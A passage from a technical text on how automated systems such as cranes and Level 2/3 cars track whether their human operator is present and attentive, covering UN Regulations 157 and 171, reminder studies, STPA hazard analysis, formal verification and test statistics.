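A controller that relies on one signal will be wrong about its operator for as long as that signal is wrong, as happened with the pedal at Waterfall. A second signal helps if it fails for different reasons. Suppose the crane's software uses both key presses and an office camera, and each wrongly indicates that a supervisor is present 5 per cent of the time when the desk is empty. If the errors are independent, both signals will be wrong only 0.25 per cent of that time.

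Suppose both signals pass through one server, which freezes 1 per cent of the time and then keeps reporting that the supervisor is present after they have left. The combined error rises to about 1.2 per cent (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025), five times the 0.25 per cent for independent signals. A third sensor of the same quality on the same server would lower it only to 1.0 per cent. A cheap sensor with its own power supply and network would be more useful than a better camera on the shared server.

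Requiring two signals to agree also makes the opposite error more common. If each signal independently misses a supervisor 10 per cent of the time when they are at the desk, at least one will miss them 19 per cent of the time. The software shouldn't record all of those moments as "absent", because in most of them the other signal still indicates that somebody is there. Recording "unknown" is more accurate and stops the software from filling the gap with an old value.

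The "unknown" status is useful only if the designers decide what the controller may do while it applies. For example, when the supervisor's status is unknown, the crane could keep moving loads inside the fence but not over the walkway. As with stored approvals, the software should check that the status is "present", not just that it isn't "absent". If "unknown" appears often and stops work each time, staff may ask for a looser check.

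Designers can keep the software from relying on old readings by giving each one an expiry time based on how quickly the operator's state changes. Once a reading expires, the status becomes "unknown" until new evidence arrives. The expiry time has to run from the moment of measurement. If it runs from the moment a message arrives, and a camera freezes on a picture of an occupied chair, the software will treat the operator as present for as long as the camera keeps sending that picture.

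None of this helps when an operator responds by reflex. In that case, the controller can pose a question that requires looking at the scene. Before a crossing, the crane's screen might display a question about which of four marked areas of the walkway has people in it. A supervisor who guesses has a 25 per cent chance of getting one such question right, and about a 6 per cent chance of getting two right.

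The software can mark an answer only if it already has the correct one, and a crane that could reliably detect people on the walkway would have less need for a supervisor. Airport X-ray machines get around this by sometimes inserting a false image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag, so the software has a correct answer to check the screener's against. The same method would be risky on the crane's live camera, because a supervisor who has seen many false pedestrians might dismiss a real one. Questions also take time and attention, so they suit quiet periods better than emergencies, and a driver at 100 km/h should not have to answer any.

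### Alerts, handovers and displays

An operator may miss a request because they are looking elsewhere or wearing headphones. Alerts that move from light to sound to vibration deal with this, since something that blocks one sense often doesn't block another. If the operator is unconscious, only another person can help, which is why alarms on ships' bridges eventually sound in someone else's cabin.

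Designers should plan this sequence backwards from the deadline. Suppose the crane can hold a load for three minutes before it has to start setting it down. A deputy needs 20 seconds to answer the call and 60 to check the walkway, so the crane has to finish trying to reach the supervisor and call the deputy within 100 seconds. If the designers add another reminder for the supervisor without shortening the others, the deputy will have too little time to decide.

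A handover can fail even when both parties are alert, if each believes the other is in control. Pilots avoid this with a spoken exchange in which one hands over the controls aloud, the other confirms taking them, and the first confirms again. A machine can do something similar by keeping control until it detects that the person has taken over, and then signalling clearly that it has let go. But people can go through the exchange out of habit, and it establishes only who is steering, not whether that person understands the situation.

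*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships and reports that remote operators' unsafe control actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. It proposes displays that estimate the operator's state and adjust the content and timing of their explanations to avoid overloading the operator. Such a display would depend on the estimate it is meant to support, so if the software wrongly judged an operator to be overloaded, it could hide the detail that would have shown them the problem.

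A simpler display would show the operator what the controller currently assumes about them. The crane's console might read "Supervisor present, last confirmed 40 seconds ago. No crossing approved." A supervisor who thought they had approved the crossing would see that the click had not registered. The operator can use the display to correct errors that no sensor would find, but only if they are awake and read it.

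The software should give more weight to some of the operator's corrections than to others. A supervisor who presses "I'm leaving the desk" has no obvious reason to lie, so the crane's software can accept this at once. Pressing "I'm paying attention" is much weaker evidence, because a distracted person may sincerely believe it, and a bored one may press it to silence an alarm. The software should require independent evidence before it raises its estimate of the supervisor's attention.

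### UN Regulation 157 as a complete loop

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) combines most of these designs. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function that steers and controls speed at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

The system starts only if the driver deliberately activates it while seated, belted and available to take over. The car must then treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate criteria have each indicated availability within the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples are blinking, eye closure, conscious head or body movements, and use of a control that only the driver can reach. The car may also judge the driver unavailable sooner, for instance if the driver's eyes stay closed.

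If the driver no longer meets the criteria, or if the car can monitor fewer than two of them, the car immediately gives a distinctive warning. The driver can end the warning with an appropriate action, so a false alarm does little harm. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car has to issue a takeover request. It issues the request without a warning first if the driver unfastens the belt or is out of the seat for more than one second.

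The request combines a visual signal with sound, vibration or both. The car also switches off any film or game on its built-in displays. Within four seconds the request must escalate and include something the driver can feel, such as brief jolts of the brakes. The car keeps driving meanwhile. If the driver doesn't take over, the car waits at least ten seconds from the start of the request before beginning its fallback action, which the regulation calls a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

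Suppose a driver loses consciousness just after giving two signs of availability, and the manufacturer has used every limit in full. At 130 km/h, the sequence would go like this:

| Time since the last signs of availability | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 to 30 s | Drives normally, because the evidence has not expired |
| 30 s | Gives the first warning |
| 45 s | Issues the takeover request |
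| 49 s | Escalates the request, with a signal the driver can feel |
| 55 s | Begins the minimum-risk manoeuvre, at the earliest |
| 64 s | Comes to a stop, if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared |

The car would travel just over two kilometres in that time. This would be very dangerous in a Level 2 car, but a car under Regulation 157 must handle traffic and failures itself throughout, and brake hard or swerve if a collision is imminent. The slow sequence is reasonable because the car does not rely on the driver to avoid a sudden obstacle. Ten seconds was also enough for nearly every waking driver in the earlier takeover calculation.

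The car can usually plan for a known event, such as the end of the approved road. The regulation requires the takeover request to come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds after the request and another 163 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared. It must therefore issue the request at least 524 metres before the approved road ends, and earlier if it brakes more gently.

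The rules for detecting a takeover avoid several of the mistakes in earlier cars. During a request, holding the steering wheel counts as taking over only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, by checking whether they are looking at the road or mirrors or which way their head is facing. A driver can also take over by steering, but the force and duration required depend partly on whether the driver appears attentive. Braking or accelerating switches the system off only if the driver is holding the wheel. The off switch needs protection against accidental use, for example by requiring two presses.

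When the system switches off, it must not automatically hand over to another function that keeps steering the car or controlling its speed. This rules out the kind of Autopilot crash in which cruise control kept the car moving after the driver had unknowingly cancelled automatic steering.

During the minimum-risk manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It must stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder if it can change lanes, or its own lane if it can't. The driver can take over before it stops. Once it has stopped, the lights stay on, the car does not move off by itself, and the driver must restart the car before using the system again.

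The loop still has weaknesses. Blinking and eye closure are separate criteria, but a car may measure both with the same camera, so one eye-tracking error could satisfy both. The regulation leaves the manufacturer to justify the combination and an approval body to check it. The attention check could also pass a driver who is looking at a phone held above the wheel, if the camera wrongly registers this as looking at the road, as Ford's did.

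The car can also communicate its side of the handover poorly. Even if the takeover request included a sound, the only confirmation that the system has switched off may be a symbol disappearing from the display. A clearer signal would be easy to add. A car that stops in its lane also becomes an obstacle like the ones the two Fords hit, so how well stopping works as a fallback depends heavily on whether the car can reach the shoulder.

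These figures come from the version in force since January 2023. UN delegates have adopted four supplements since then, and the summaries on the *UN R157* (2022) page of GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, mention no change to the timings. UN delegates adopted a broader regulation for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), and it will take over part of this field. A proposed fifth supplement would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation 157, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).

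### UN Regulation 171 and the driver who must keep watching

UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems. The original version, which EUR-Lex publishes and which came into force in September 2024, requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and the direction of the driver's eyes or head. Looking at the dashboard does not count as watching the road. Above 10 km/h, the limits are:

| Stage | Eyes away from the road | Hands off the wheel |
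|---|---|---|
| First request | After 5 s at the latest | After 5 s, or up to 10 s if the driver is not looking away |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | Within another 3 s | Within another 10 s |
| Order to take direct control | Within another 5 s | No separate limit |
| Car begins to stop by itself | Within 10 s of the stronger request | Within 10 s of the stronger request |

A driver who looks away and never looks back could therefore travel for 18 seconds, or 650 metres at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop. This is much shorter than the 55 seconds in the Regulation 157 example, but the danger is greater because the driver may have to intervene at any point.

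Regulations 157 and 171 both set a ten-second limit. Under Regulation 157, the car must give the driver at least ten seconds before it acts, which protects a driver who has been allowed to look away. Regulation 171 does not allow the driver to look away, so to protect everybody from a driver who does, it lets the car continue for at most ten seconds after a stronger warning has failed.

Regulation 171 is less strict about repeated short glances away from the road. A forward look of only 0.2 seconds can count as renewed attention if the manufacturer considers it sufficient for the situation. This is the same duration that reset Ford's timer before the San Antonio crash. Manufacturers must have a strategy for several short looks away in a row, such as requiring a longer look back at the road, but the original version of the regulation sets no figures for it.

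The rules for manoeuvres show how a car can use an uncertain operator model. If the car proposes a lane change and the driver doesn't confirm it, the car must not start. Even after a confirmation, it must check that the path is clear and that the reason for the manoeuvre still exists, so the approval lapses if the situation changes. If the car temporarily can't tell where the driver is looking, the rules treat this as a separate status in which the car must not leave its lane.

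Another rule is looser because it allows a manoeuvre when the car has not detected that the driver is disengaged, rather than requiring the car to detect that the driver is engaged. The car would meet this rule even if its camera had failed to detect that the driver was using a phone.

If the car begins stopping by itself more than once because of the driver's prolonged inattention, it must lock the driver out of the system until they next start the car. This gives drivers a reason to respond early, but a monitor that misreads a particular driver can lock out someone who was paying attention.

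The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, reports in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) that the latest amendments to the regulation, which UN delegates adopted in June 2026, allow cars to overtake and perform other manoeuvres without the driver's explicit confirmation. Drivers may have their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere, including in towns. A lane change that used to require the driver's consent can now go ahead unless the driver intervenes, so the car depends more on its estimate of the driver's attention.

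The original version already partly allowed for such manoeuvres by asking for at least three seconds' notice where possible. An attentive driver can probably object in that time, but one who has to put down a phone first may not.

At the January meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new version added permitted uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the last one. Norway welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but feared that hands-off driving and unconfirmed manoeuvres would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. Its concern seems justified, because people may assume that a car that overtakes by itself doesn't need watching.

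A further proposal would amend the previous version of the rules to let cars withhold hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). Delegates are due to vote on it in November 2026. Cars that use this option would lose one of two signals and rely mainly on the camera.

### Euro NCAP's treatment of unresponsive drivers

Manufacturers want points from Euro NCAP, the safety-rating programme, although it can't forbid anything. Since 2023 it has classed drivers as unresponsive if their gaze does not return to the road within three seconds of a distraction warning, or if their eyes stay closed for six seconds. Its 2026 ratings give credit to cars that bring themselves to a controlled stop when the driver is unresponsive.

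If a car warned the driver after three seconds of looking away, it could class the driver as unresponsive after about six seconds, well before the 18 seconds in Regulation 171. The two times are not quite comparable, because the car still has to decide how to intervene after it classifies the driver.

Euro NCAP's approach also covers people driving without automation, so it can help a driver who has a stroke when no lane-keeping system is steering. But the car then has to take control from someone who never handed it over. If it has misjudged the driver, it will start braking while an alert person is steering, and possibly while they are overtaking. Active steering or braking is evidence that the car has misjudged the driver, so it should cancel the intervention at once.

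A warning may still help in cars that have no system to stop them. At the UN, all 35 countries present voted to adopt a separate regulation, No. 183, on systems that warn drivers about prolonged visual distraction, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

### Whether attention reminders work

Drivers usually respond to warnings, especially those with sound or vibration, and regulators assume that a warned driver becomes attentive. But responding to alerts takes up only a small part of a journey, and what drivers do the rest of the time matters more.

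In a study published in 2021 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 20 volunteers drove partially automated cars for about a month, 10 of them in a Volvo that could steer itself within its lane. By the end, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using this feature as they had been at the start. They were also 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

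In a later study, from 2024, 29 people who drove a Volvo with the same kind of system were distracted for about 30 per cent of the time they used it. In another study that year, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for more than 12,000 miles and received 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles. They typically responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the steering wheel, so few reminders escalated.

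By that measure the reminders worked very well, but the video from the Teslas was less reassuring. Over the weeks, the drivers more often looked away, did something else or kept their hands off the wheel during the reminders and in the ten seconds before and after them. They also took their hands off again sooner after a reminder stopped. They had apparently learned how much inattention the system allowed and what they had to do to satisfy its checks.

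The study can't show that the reminders caused this, because all 14 drivers received them. Without reminders, drivers might have relaxed just as much, or more, as they came to trust the steering. The drivers were also a small group of volunteers who knew that cameras were recording them, so they may have behaved differently from ordinary owners. Still, the study is good evidence that a quick response to a reminder does not mean the driver is supervising the car.

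If drivers learn to satisfy the monitor, what they learn depends on what it measures. With a steering-torque sensor, they learn to nudge the wheel, which does little to help them spot a stopped car. They at least learn to look up if the monitor is a gaze camera. But if a fifth of a second is enough to satisfy it, they will learn to look up for only that long, so the required look should be long enough for a driver to take in the road. Designers can't stop drivers from finding the easiest way to avoid an alert, but they can try to ensure that it also helps drivers notice hazards.

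Reminders that come at fixed intervals are especially easy for drivers to learn. Varying the interval would make it harder for a driver to wait until just before the next one, though it might also make the car seem unpredictable. Locking drivers out of the system is a stronger incentive. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed about 600 regular users of driver-assistance systems. Around 40 per cent of those with Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise said that the system had switched off while they were driving and would not restart. The survey does not show whether drivers watched the road more closely after these lockouts.

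A better test would compare similar drivers with different kinds of reminder and measure how soon they notice a real or staged hazard between reminders. Until somebody does this on a large scale, the evidence supports the claim that reminders briefly bring a driver's hands back to the wheel or eyes back to the road, but it is much weaker on whether they keep the driver paying attention.

### The costs of monitoring

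About half of the reminders in the Tesla study came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. That would be nearly 2,000 alerts to people who were already doing roughly what the reminders were meant to prompt. Some of these drivers may have been looking at a phone, so not all of the alerts were useless, but a driver who is watching the road with a hand on the wheel learns from each one that the alert means very little.

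A false alarm does less harm if the first warning is quiet and easy to clear, as in Regulation 157. Designers can then set that warning to trigger easily and keep the loud alerts for drivers who don't respond. But even a quiet message draws the driver's eyes to the dashboard, so a monitor that shows one every few minutes becomes a distraction itself.

Checks can take up much of a remote operator's time. If a supervisor has six machines and each requires a five-second response every two minutes, responding takes 15 minutes of every hour. One response could serve all six machines as evidence that the supervisor is at the desk, but not as evidence of attention, because a supervisor who has just looked closely at one machine has looked away from the other five. Reducing the number of machines would help more than any improvement to the checks.

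Cameras that watch people also collect information others may want. Reuters reported in 2023 that groups of Tesla employees had privately shared videos recorded by customers' cars. European Union law requires systems that warn of drowsiness or distraction to keep only the data they need, delete it immediately after processing, and not give it to third parties.

Such rules make crashes harder to investigate. The NTSB could reconstruct the San Antonio driver's glances only because the Ford had stored five seconds of gaze data. Regulation 157 offers a compromise. Its recorder must log that the car issued a takeover request and whether the reason was an unavailable driver or an empty seat, which doesn't require a picture of anyone. Investigators can learn from the log which reason the car recorded, but not whether it was correct.

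An employer might use the same camera to count breaks or compare employees. Employees would then have a reason to fool it even when they are working properly, which would make the operator model less accurate. An employer that wants accurate readings should therefore keep them out of performance reviews.

Monitors also work better for some people than for others. In 2022 Chang Yan, a Chinese car blogger, complained that his Xpeng's driver-assistance system kept treating him as asleep because his eyes are small. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women in up to 34.7 per cent of images, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Driver monitors perform a different task and often use infrared light, so these figures do not apply to them. But the study shows that error rates can differ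 widely between groups even when a product's overall accuracy looks good.

An average error rate can easily hide this in a car. Suppose a monitor gives false alarms in 1 per cent of checks for most drivers, but in 21 per cent for one driver in 20. Its overall false-alarm rate is only 2 per cent (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 21), but a driver in the smaller group gets 21 times as many false alarms as the others and is far more likely to be locked out of the system. Manufacturers should therefore publish error rates for different groups as well as the average.

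Eyewear and disability cause similar problems. Some sunglasses block infrared light, drooping eyelids can look like sleep, and a person with a squint may have one eye on the road while the camera tracks the other. A driver who can't turn their neck may check the mirrors with their eyes alone. Someone who steers with one hand and an adapted control may not produce the pattern of touch the car is designed to detect, and a deaf driver won't hear a chime.

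Adjusting the monitor to each person would reduce some of these errors, but a camera adjusted to a driver whose eyes normally look half closed will be worse at detecting when that driver is falling asleep. Offering drivers a choice of signals is probably better. Regulation 157 allows this in principle, because a driver whose eyes the camera misreads could still show availability by moving their head and using a control. The simplest control would be a button on the steering wheel, although drivers could again learn to press it without thinking.

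## Finding wrong assumptions by analysis, testing and records

A wrong assumption about the operator can go unnoticed for years. If supervisors log in every morning and answer every request, the crane's software will appear to detect correctly whether someone is watching. Designers can look for such assumptions in the design before the crane is built, test situations where the assumptions might fail, and check the records once the crane is in use.

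### STPA on the crane

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), described in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, works back in four steps from outcomes that must not happen to their possible causes.

The analysts begin with losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the people involved find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. For the crane, the lists could be:

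- **Losses:** death or injury (L-1), damage to property (L-2), and lost working time (L-3).
- **Hazards:** a load hangs or moves over people (H-1), a load comes too close to a structure or vehicle (H-2), and a load stays in the air longer than the crane can safely hold it (H-3).

"The supervisor is distracted" is not on the list because it is a possible cause of a hazard, and causes come in the last step. High wind is not on the list either, because the designers cannot control the weather. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "loads must not hang or move over people".

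In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram with the highest authority at the top. The site manager sets the rules and staffing, the supervisor approves or vetoes actions and orders stops, and the crane's controller drives the motors. Commands go down and feedback goes up. The controller also needs information about the supervisor above it, such as signs that the supervisor is there. STPA allows arrows that are neither commands nor feedback, so the analysts can draw one from the console to the controller for this information. If they leave it out, they may never ask what happens when the information is wrong.

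They then list what the controller has to know for each of its responsibilities, and which signal provides it.

| Responsibility | What the controller has to know | Signal in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Start a lift inside the fence unless the supervisor objects | The supervisor is watching and able to object | Console login |
| Carry a load over the walkway only with approval | The supervisor has approved this crossing | "Approve" button, linked to the crossing's number |
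| Set the load down before holding becomes unsafe | How long the load has been hanging, and the wind speed | Timer and wind gauge |

The first row already reveals a problem, because a login does not show that anyone is watching.

The third step is to check each of the controller's actions against the four types of unsafe control action. Two examples are enough to show the method.

| Type | Moving a load | Calling the deputy |
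|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The crane does not set down a hanging load when the wind becomes too strong (H-3) | It does not call when the supervisor has left and a load is hanging (H-3) |
| Provided | It starts a lift when someone is in the lifting area and nobody has checked (H-1) | It calls while the supervisor is guiding the load, so two people give orders (H-2) |
| Wrong time or order | It crosses the walkway after people have returned to it (H-1) | It calls when too little time remains to check the walkway (H-1, H-3) |
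| Wrong duration | It keeps moving after someone has stepped into the load's path (H-1) | Does not apply, because a call is a single action |

The analysts must keep an entry even if a safeguard exists, because STPA requires them to consider the worst case. The yard's fence should keep visitors out of the lifting area, but somebody may have left the gate open. The analysts also make a table of the supervisor's unsafe actions, such as approving a crossing while people are on the walkway.

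In the last step, they write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might occur or why a safe one might have no effect. For example, a veto has no effect if the network loses it.

### From a stale login to a testable requirement

One entry in the table was that the crane starts a lift when someone is in the lifting area and nobody has checked. The analysts work backwards from it:

1. **Why would the controller start the lift?** It announced the lift, and 30 seconds passed without a veto. Its rule allows it to proceed if the supervisor is present and does not object.
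2. **Why did it treat the supervisor as present?** The console reported an open login.
3. **Was the report false?** No. The supervisor had logged in at 7 a.m. and the session was still open. The controller received correct feedback and drew the wrong conclusion from it.
4. **Why was the session still open?** The supervisor went to lunch at 12.10 without logging out. The firm had switched off automatic logout because it kept interrupting people who were watching a load.

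At 12.20 a delivery driver walks through the open gate, and the crane lifts a load above him. The console, the network and the crane have worked as designed, so an analysis that looked only for broken parts could miss this scenario. Leveson and Thomas consider a scenario unfinished until it explains why the feedback was inadequate. If the analysts had stopped at the second question, they might have recommended a more reliable login server, which would not have stopped the crane from lifting the load above the driver.

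The scenario leads to a requirement:

*The crane must not start a lift on the supervisor's silence unless the console has registered an action by the supervisor in the previous 60 seconds. An open login does not count as an action. Without one, the crane must record the supervisor's status as unknown and leave the load on the ground.*

The 60-second limit comes from the earlier calculation, in which a key press stopped being good enough evidence after one minute. A tester can check the limit by pressing a key, leaving the desk, and timing the announcement so that the veto window ends 61 seconds after the key press. The crane should hold in this test, and also if the tester resends an old key press with a new arrival time.

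But if the window ends after 59 seconds, the crane will meet the requirement and lift with nobody at the desk. The requirement makes this scenario rarer but still possible, because a recent key press doesn't show that anyone has checked the lifting area. It would be better to require explicit approval for any lift when a person could be inside the fence.

According to the handbook, comparisons with older methods found that STPA identified every scenario the others did and many more, at lower cost. This is the developers' own assessment, and an STPA analysis still depends on somebody thinking to ask about the login. STPA also gives no probabilities. Leveson argues that software and people do not fail at random in the way such figures require. The analysis can therefore show that a supervisor might leave without logging out, but not how often this happens.

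### When authority changes hands

The lunch break also shows that examining one controller at a time can miss a hazard. The supervisor can safely leave if the deputy has taken over, and the deputy can safely wait for a call if the supervisor is still there. But if the supervisor leaves while the deputy is waiting for a call, nobody is watching.

Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, an MIT doctoral thesis from 2024, extends STPA to such combinations. The method, STPA-Teaming, looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. On the crane, these could be:

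- **Gap:** the supervisor has left and the deputy has not taken over.
- **Overlap:** both answer the same request, and one approves while the other refuses.
- **Transfer:** the deputy takes over during a lift without knowing why the supervisor paused it.
- **Mismatch:** the deputy expects to approve crossings, but the software accepts the deputy's decisions only for lifts inside the fence.

The number of combinations grows quickly. If the supervisor, the deputy and the crane each have five possible actions, and each action may or may not occur, there are 32,768 combinations (2 to the power of 15). Kopeikin handles them with an algorithm that works on abstract versions of them. Kopeikin also defines nine features of collaboration, such as changes of authority and helping another controller do its job, and uses them to look for causes. *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems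 theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) had applied the same framework to 101 interactions in aerospace systems.

In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, STPA-Teaming found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis using any method might have found something new, and the inventor of STPA-Teaming ran this analysis.

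A related method, STPA-Coordination, examines nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, feedback and predictability. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) applied it to a five-day Norwegian military course for drone operators. The students controlled up to three drones and alternated between two jobs. The mission operator assigned tasks and studied what the drones saw, and the vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries.

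When operators switched jobs, they sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a request from an equal. This confusion delayed tasks and left people with different expectations of who would do what. A microphone or a gaze camera would not have revealed the problem, because the operators were present, attentive and talking to each other. Stensrud and colleagues recommend that the interface show who has authority to give each command. Their detailed analysis covers only one session, in February 2024, so it is evidence that the confusion occurs but little evidence of how common it is.

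The crane could avoid most of this by recording one named holder of authority for each kind of decision. A transfer would take effect only when the new holder accepted it, and the crane would start nothing new until then.

### Hazards that nobody foresaw

Harel (2026), in *STPD*, criticizes STPA for relying on engineers to identify most hazardous scenarios during design. Staff, software and working conditions change afterwards, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty yes-or-no conditions produce more than a million combinations.

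One of Harel's examples is an incident at Kandahar in 2001, when replacing a GPS unit's battery reset the unit and it gave its own position instead of the target's. He attributes the failure to a mismatch between the unit's mode and its users' task. He proposes that systems keep an explicit record of the current scenario, check while running that every component is operating under that scenario, and suspend normal operation if one isn't. If the system can't determine which scenario applies, it should allow only cautious actions.

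He is right that a list of causes will never be complete. But a single entry in an STPA analysis can cover many states, so analysts don't have to go through a million of them one at a time. The entry about lifting when nobody has checked covers every state in which that happens, whatever the cause. Leveson and Thomas advise starting with no more than about seven to ten hazards and revising them as the analysis continues. Requiring a check before each lift enforces the constraint directly, so it also protects against causes that the analysis missed.

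Runtime checks also depend on foresight, because someone has to define the scenarios and decide what counts as a mismatch. If the crane's check had used the login, it would have found nothing wrong at 12.20. Harel acknowledges that his approach makes the analysis considerably more complex, and additional checks can also go wrong.

The two approaches work well together if designers turn the assumptions in their analysis into runtime checks. For example, if the 30-second veto window is based on each supervisor watching two machines, the software can count the machines assigned to each desk. When the firm assigns a third machine, the crane stops treating silence as agreement until someone has reviewed the 30-second window.

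### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model of a system has a certain property. In one common form, model checking, a program explores every state that the model can reach. Designers can include a simple model of the supervisor, who might log in, leave, return, approve, veto or do nothing.

Even a small model can reveal the lunch-break problem. It could track whether the supervisor is present or away, whether the login is open or closed, whether the request is absent, pending, approved or expired, and whether the load is on the ground, hanging or moving, which makes 48 combinations (2 × 2 × 4 × 3). The program would check the claim that no lift starts while the supervisor is away and quickly find a counterexample in which the supervisor logs in and leaves, the crane announces a lift, the window expires and the load rises.

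The strongest proofs assume very little about the person. If the modelled supervisor can do anything at any time, and the network can lose any message, a successful proof shows that no sequence of events in the model ends in a crossing without a recorded approval. The same technique could have revealed that the automated workflows could continue after a user clicked "Reject".

But a supervisor who can do anything might never answer, so designers cannot prove that the crane will ever finish its work. To prove that, they have to add an assumption, such as a reply within 30 seconds, and the proof then applies only to supervisors who reply that quickly. Similarly, a proof that the 737 MAX was safe if pilots responded as Boeing assumed could have been correct without showing that the plane was safe for crews who responded differently.

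In the model, "approved" means that someone pressed a button. A proof about the model can't establish that the supervisor read the request, that two people don't share a login, or that the camera is showing the right walkway. The real software may also differ from the model. Some tools also calculate probabilities, but if designers enter 90 per cent for the supervisor's availability and the true figure is 30 per cent, the tool will produce a precise but incorrect result.

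### Staging the awkward cases

Tests with real people and equipment can check some of what a proof has to assume. For the crane, they should include at least these situations:

| Situation | How to stage it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | The supervisor leaves without logging out, or a cleaner moves the mouse | Time until the status changes, and what the crane does meanwhile |
| Distraction | The supervisor reads a phone held in front of the screen, or concentrates on another machine | Share of episodes that the monitor detects |
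| Incapacity | An actor slumps in several postures, including against the controls | Whether the console still registers a person who can respond |
| Broken link | A tester cuts one direction at a time, delays messages, resends old ones or freezes the camera picture | Whether the status becomes "unknown" and the crane holds |
| Answers by reflex | Testers mix requests that the supervisor should refuse into a long simulated shift | Share of those requests approved, and the time before each click |

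The most useful cases to test are those in which an unavailable operator produces the same signals as an available one. The phone above the steering wheel and the legs resting on the train pedal were harder to detect than an empty chair, and investigators tested both only after people had died.

Incapacity is hard to stage because testers can't make a volunteer unconscious, and an actor's muscles don't go as limp as those of someone who has collapsed. A weighted dummy can supplement the actor in tests of pedals and grips but is less useful for testing a camera. Testers can study real drowsiness with sleep-deprived volunteers on a closed track if a second person has working controls.

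Operators take time to fall into approving requests by reflex, so testers could plant 10 bad requests among 500 over several shifts, with the crane's motors disconnected. Participants should agree beforehand to unannounced checks, but testers should not tell them how many to expect, because they will then look for them.

Faults also need testing in combination. Boeing tested pilots without the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. A crane test would make the same mistake if the link failed only on quiet afternoons with an alert supervisor. Testers can stage such combinations safely in simulators, but Stensrud and colleagues warn that theirs lacked realistic stress and time pressure, which limits how well the results apply to real flights. Testers should run ordinary shifts with attentive supervisors too, because a monitor that always reported "absent" would pass a test made up only of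 staged absences.

### What 300 clean trials prove

A monitor that detects all 300 staged absences may still miss others. If it missed 1 per cent of absences, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect result (0.99 to the power of 300). The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, but not lower ones.

The limit, p, solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where n is the number of trials. For large n, p is close to 3/n.

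| Independent trials without a miss | Highest miss rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on how often the situation arises. If supervisors across a firm's yards leave their desks 200 times a day, a 1 per cent miss rate would mean two undetected absences daily. One miss in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

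The trials also have to be independent, and tests with people often aren't. For example, the 300 trials might come from 10 volunteers who each took part 30 times. If the camera always fails for one person in 20 because of their glasses or eye shape, there is a 60 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 10) that none of the volunteers is such a person, and the test could then have a perfect result. After a perfect result with only 10 people, the monitor could still plausibly fail for up to 26 per cent of the population.

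Running more trials does not show how the controller handles situations that nobody staged. Thirty thousand trials with an empty desk would not show how it responds to a supervisor asleep in the chair. Testing every rare case thousands of times would also be too expensive, so designers need records from ordinary use.

### Gaps in the BlueCruise records

Such records can be incomplete, as they were in the two BlueCruise crashes. Each car had several recorders, which Ford had designed for different purposes, and the NTSB had to combine their data. In both crashes, the airbag module recorded speed, braking and steering for the last 5 seconds, but not whether BlueCruise was on. The table covers two other modules in the car and two telematics programmes, which send data to the manufacturer wirelessly.

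| Recorder | What Ford designed it to keep | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-monitoring module | Gaze, the attention rating and one photograph, from the last 5 seconds | Worked | Worked |
| BlueCruise module | Detected vehicles, warnings and road images, from the last 2 seconds | Recorded nothing | Worked |
| Main telematics programme | Driving data once a second on approved highways | Stopped 5 minutes 30 seconds before the crash | Nothing from this trip |
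| Monitoring telematics programme | Changes in attention status and alerts | Last entry 6 seconds before | Last entry 23 seconds before |

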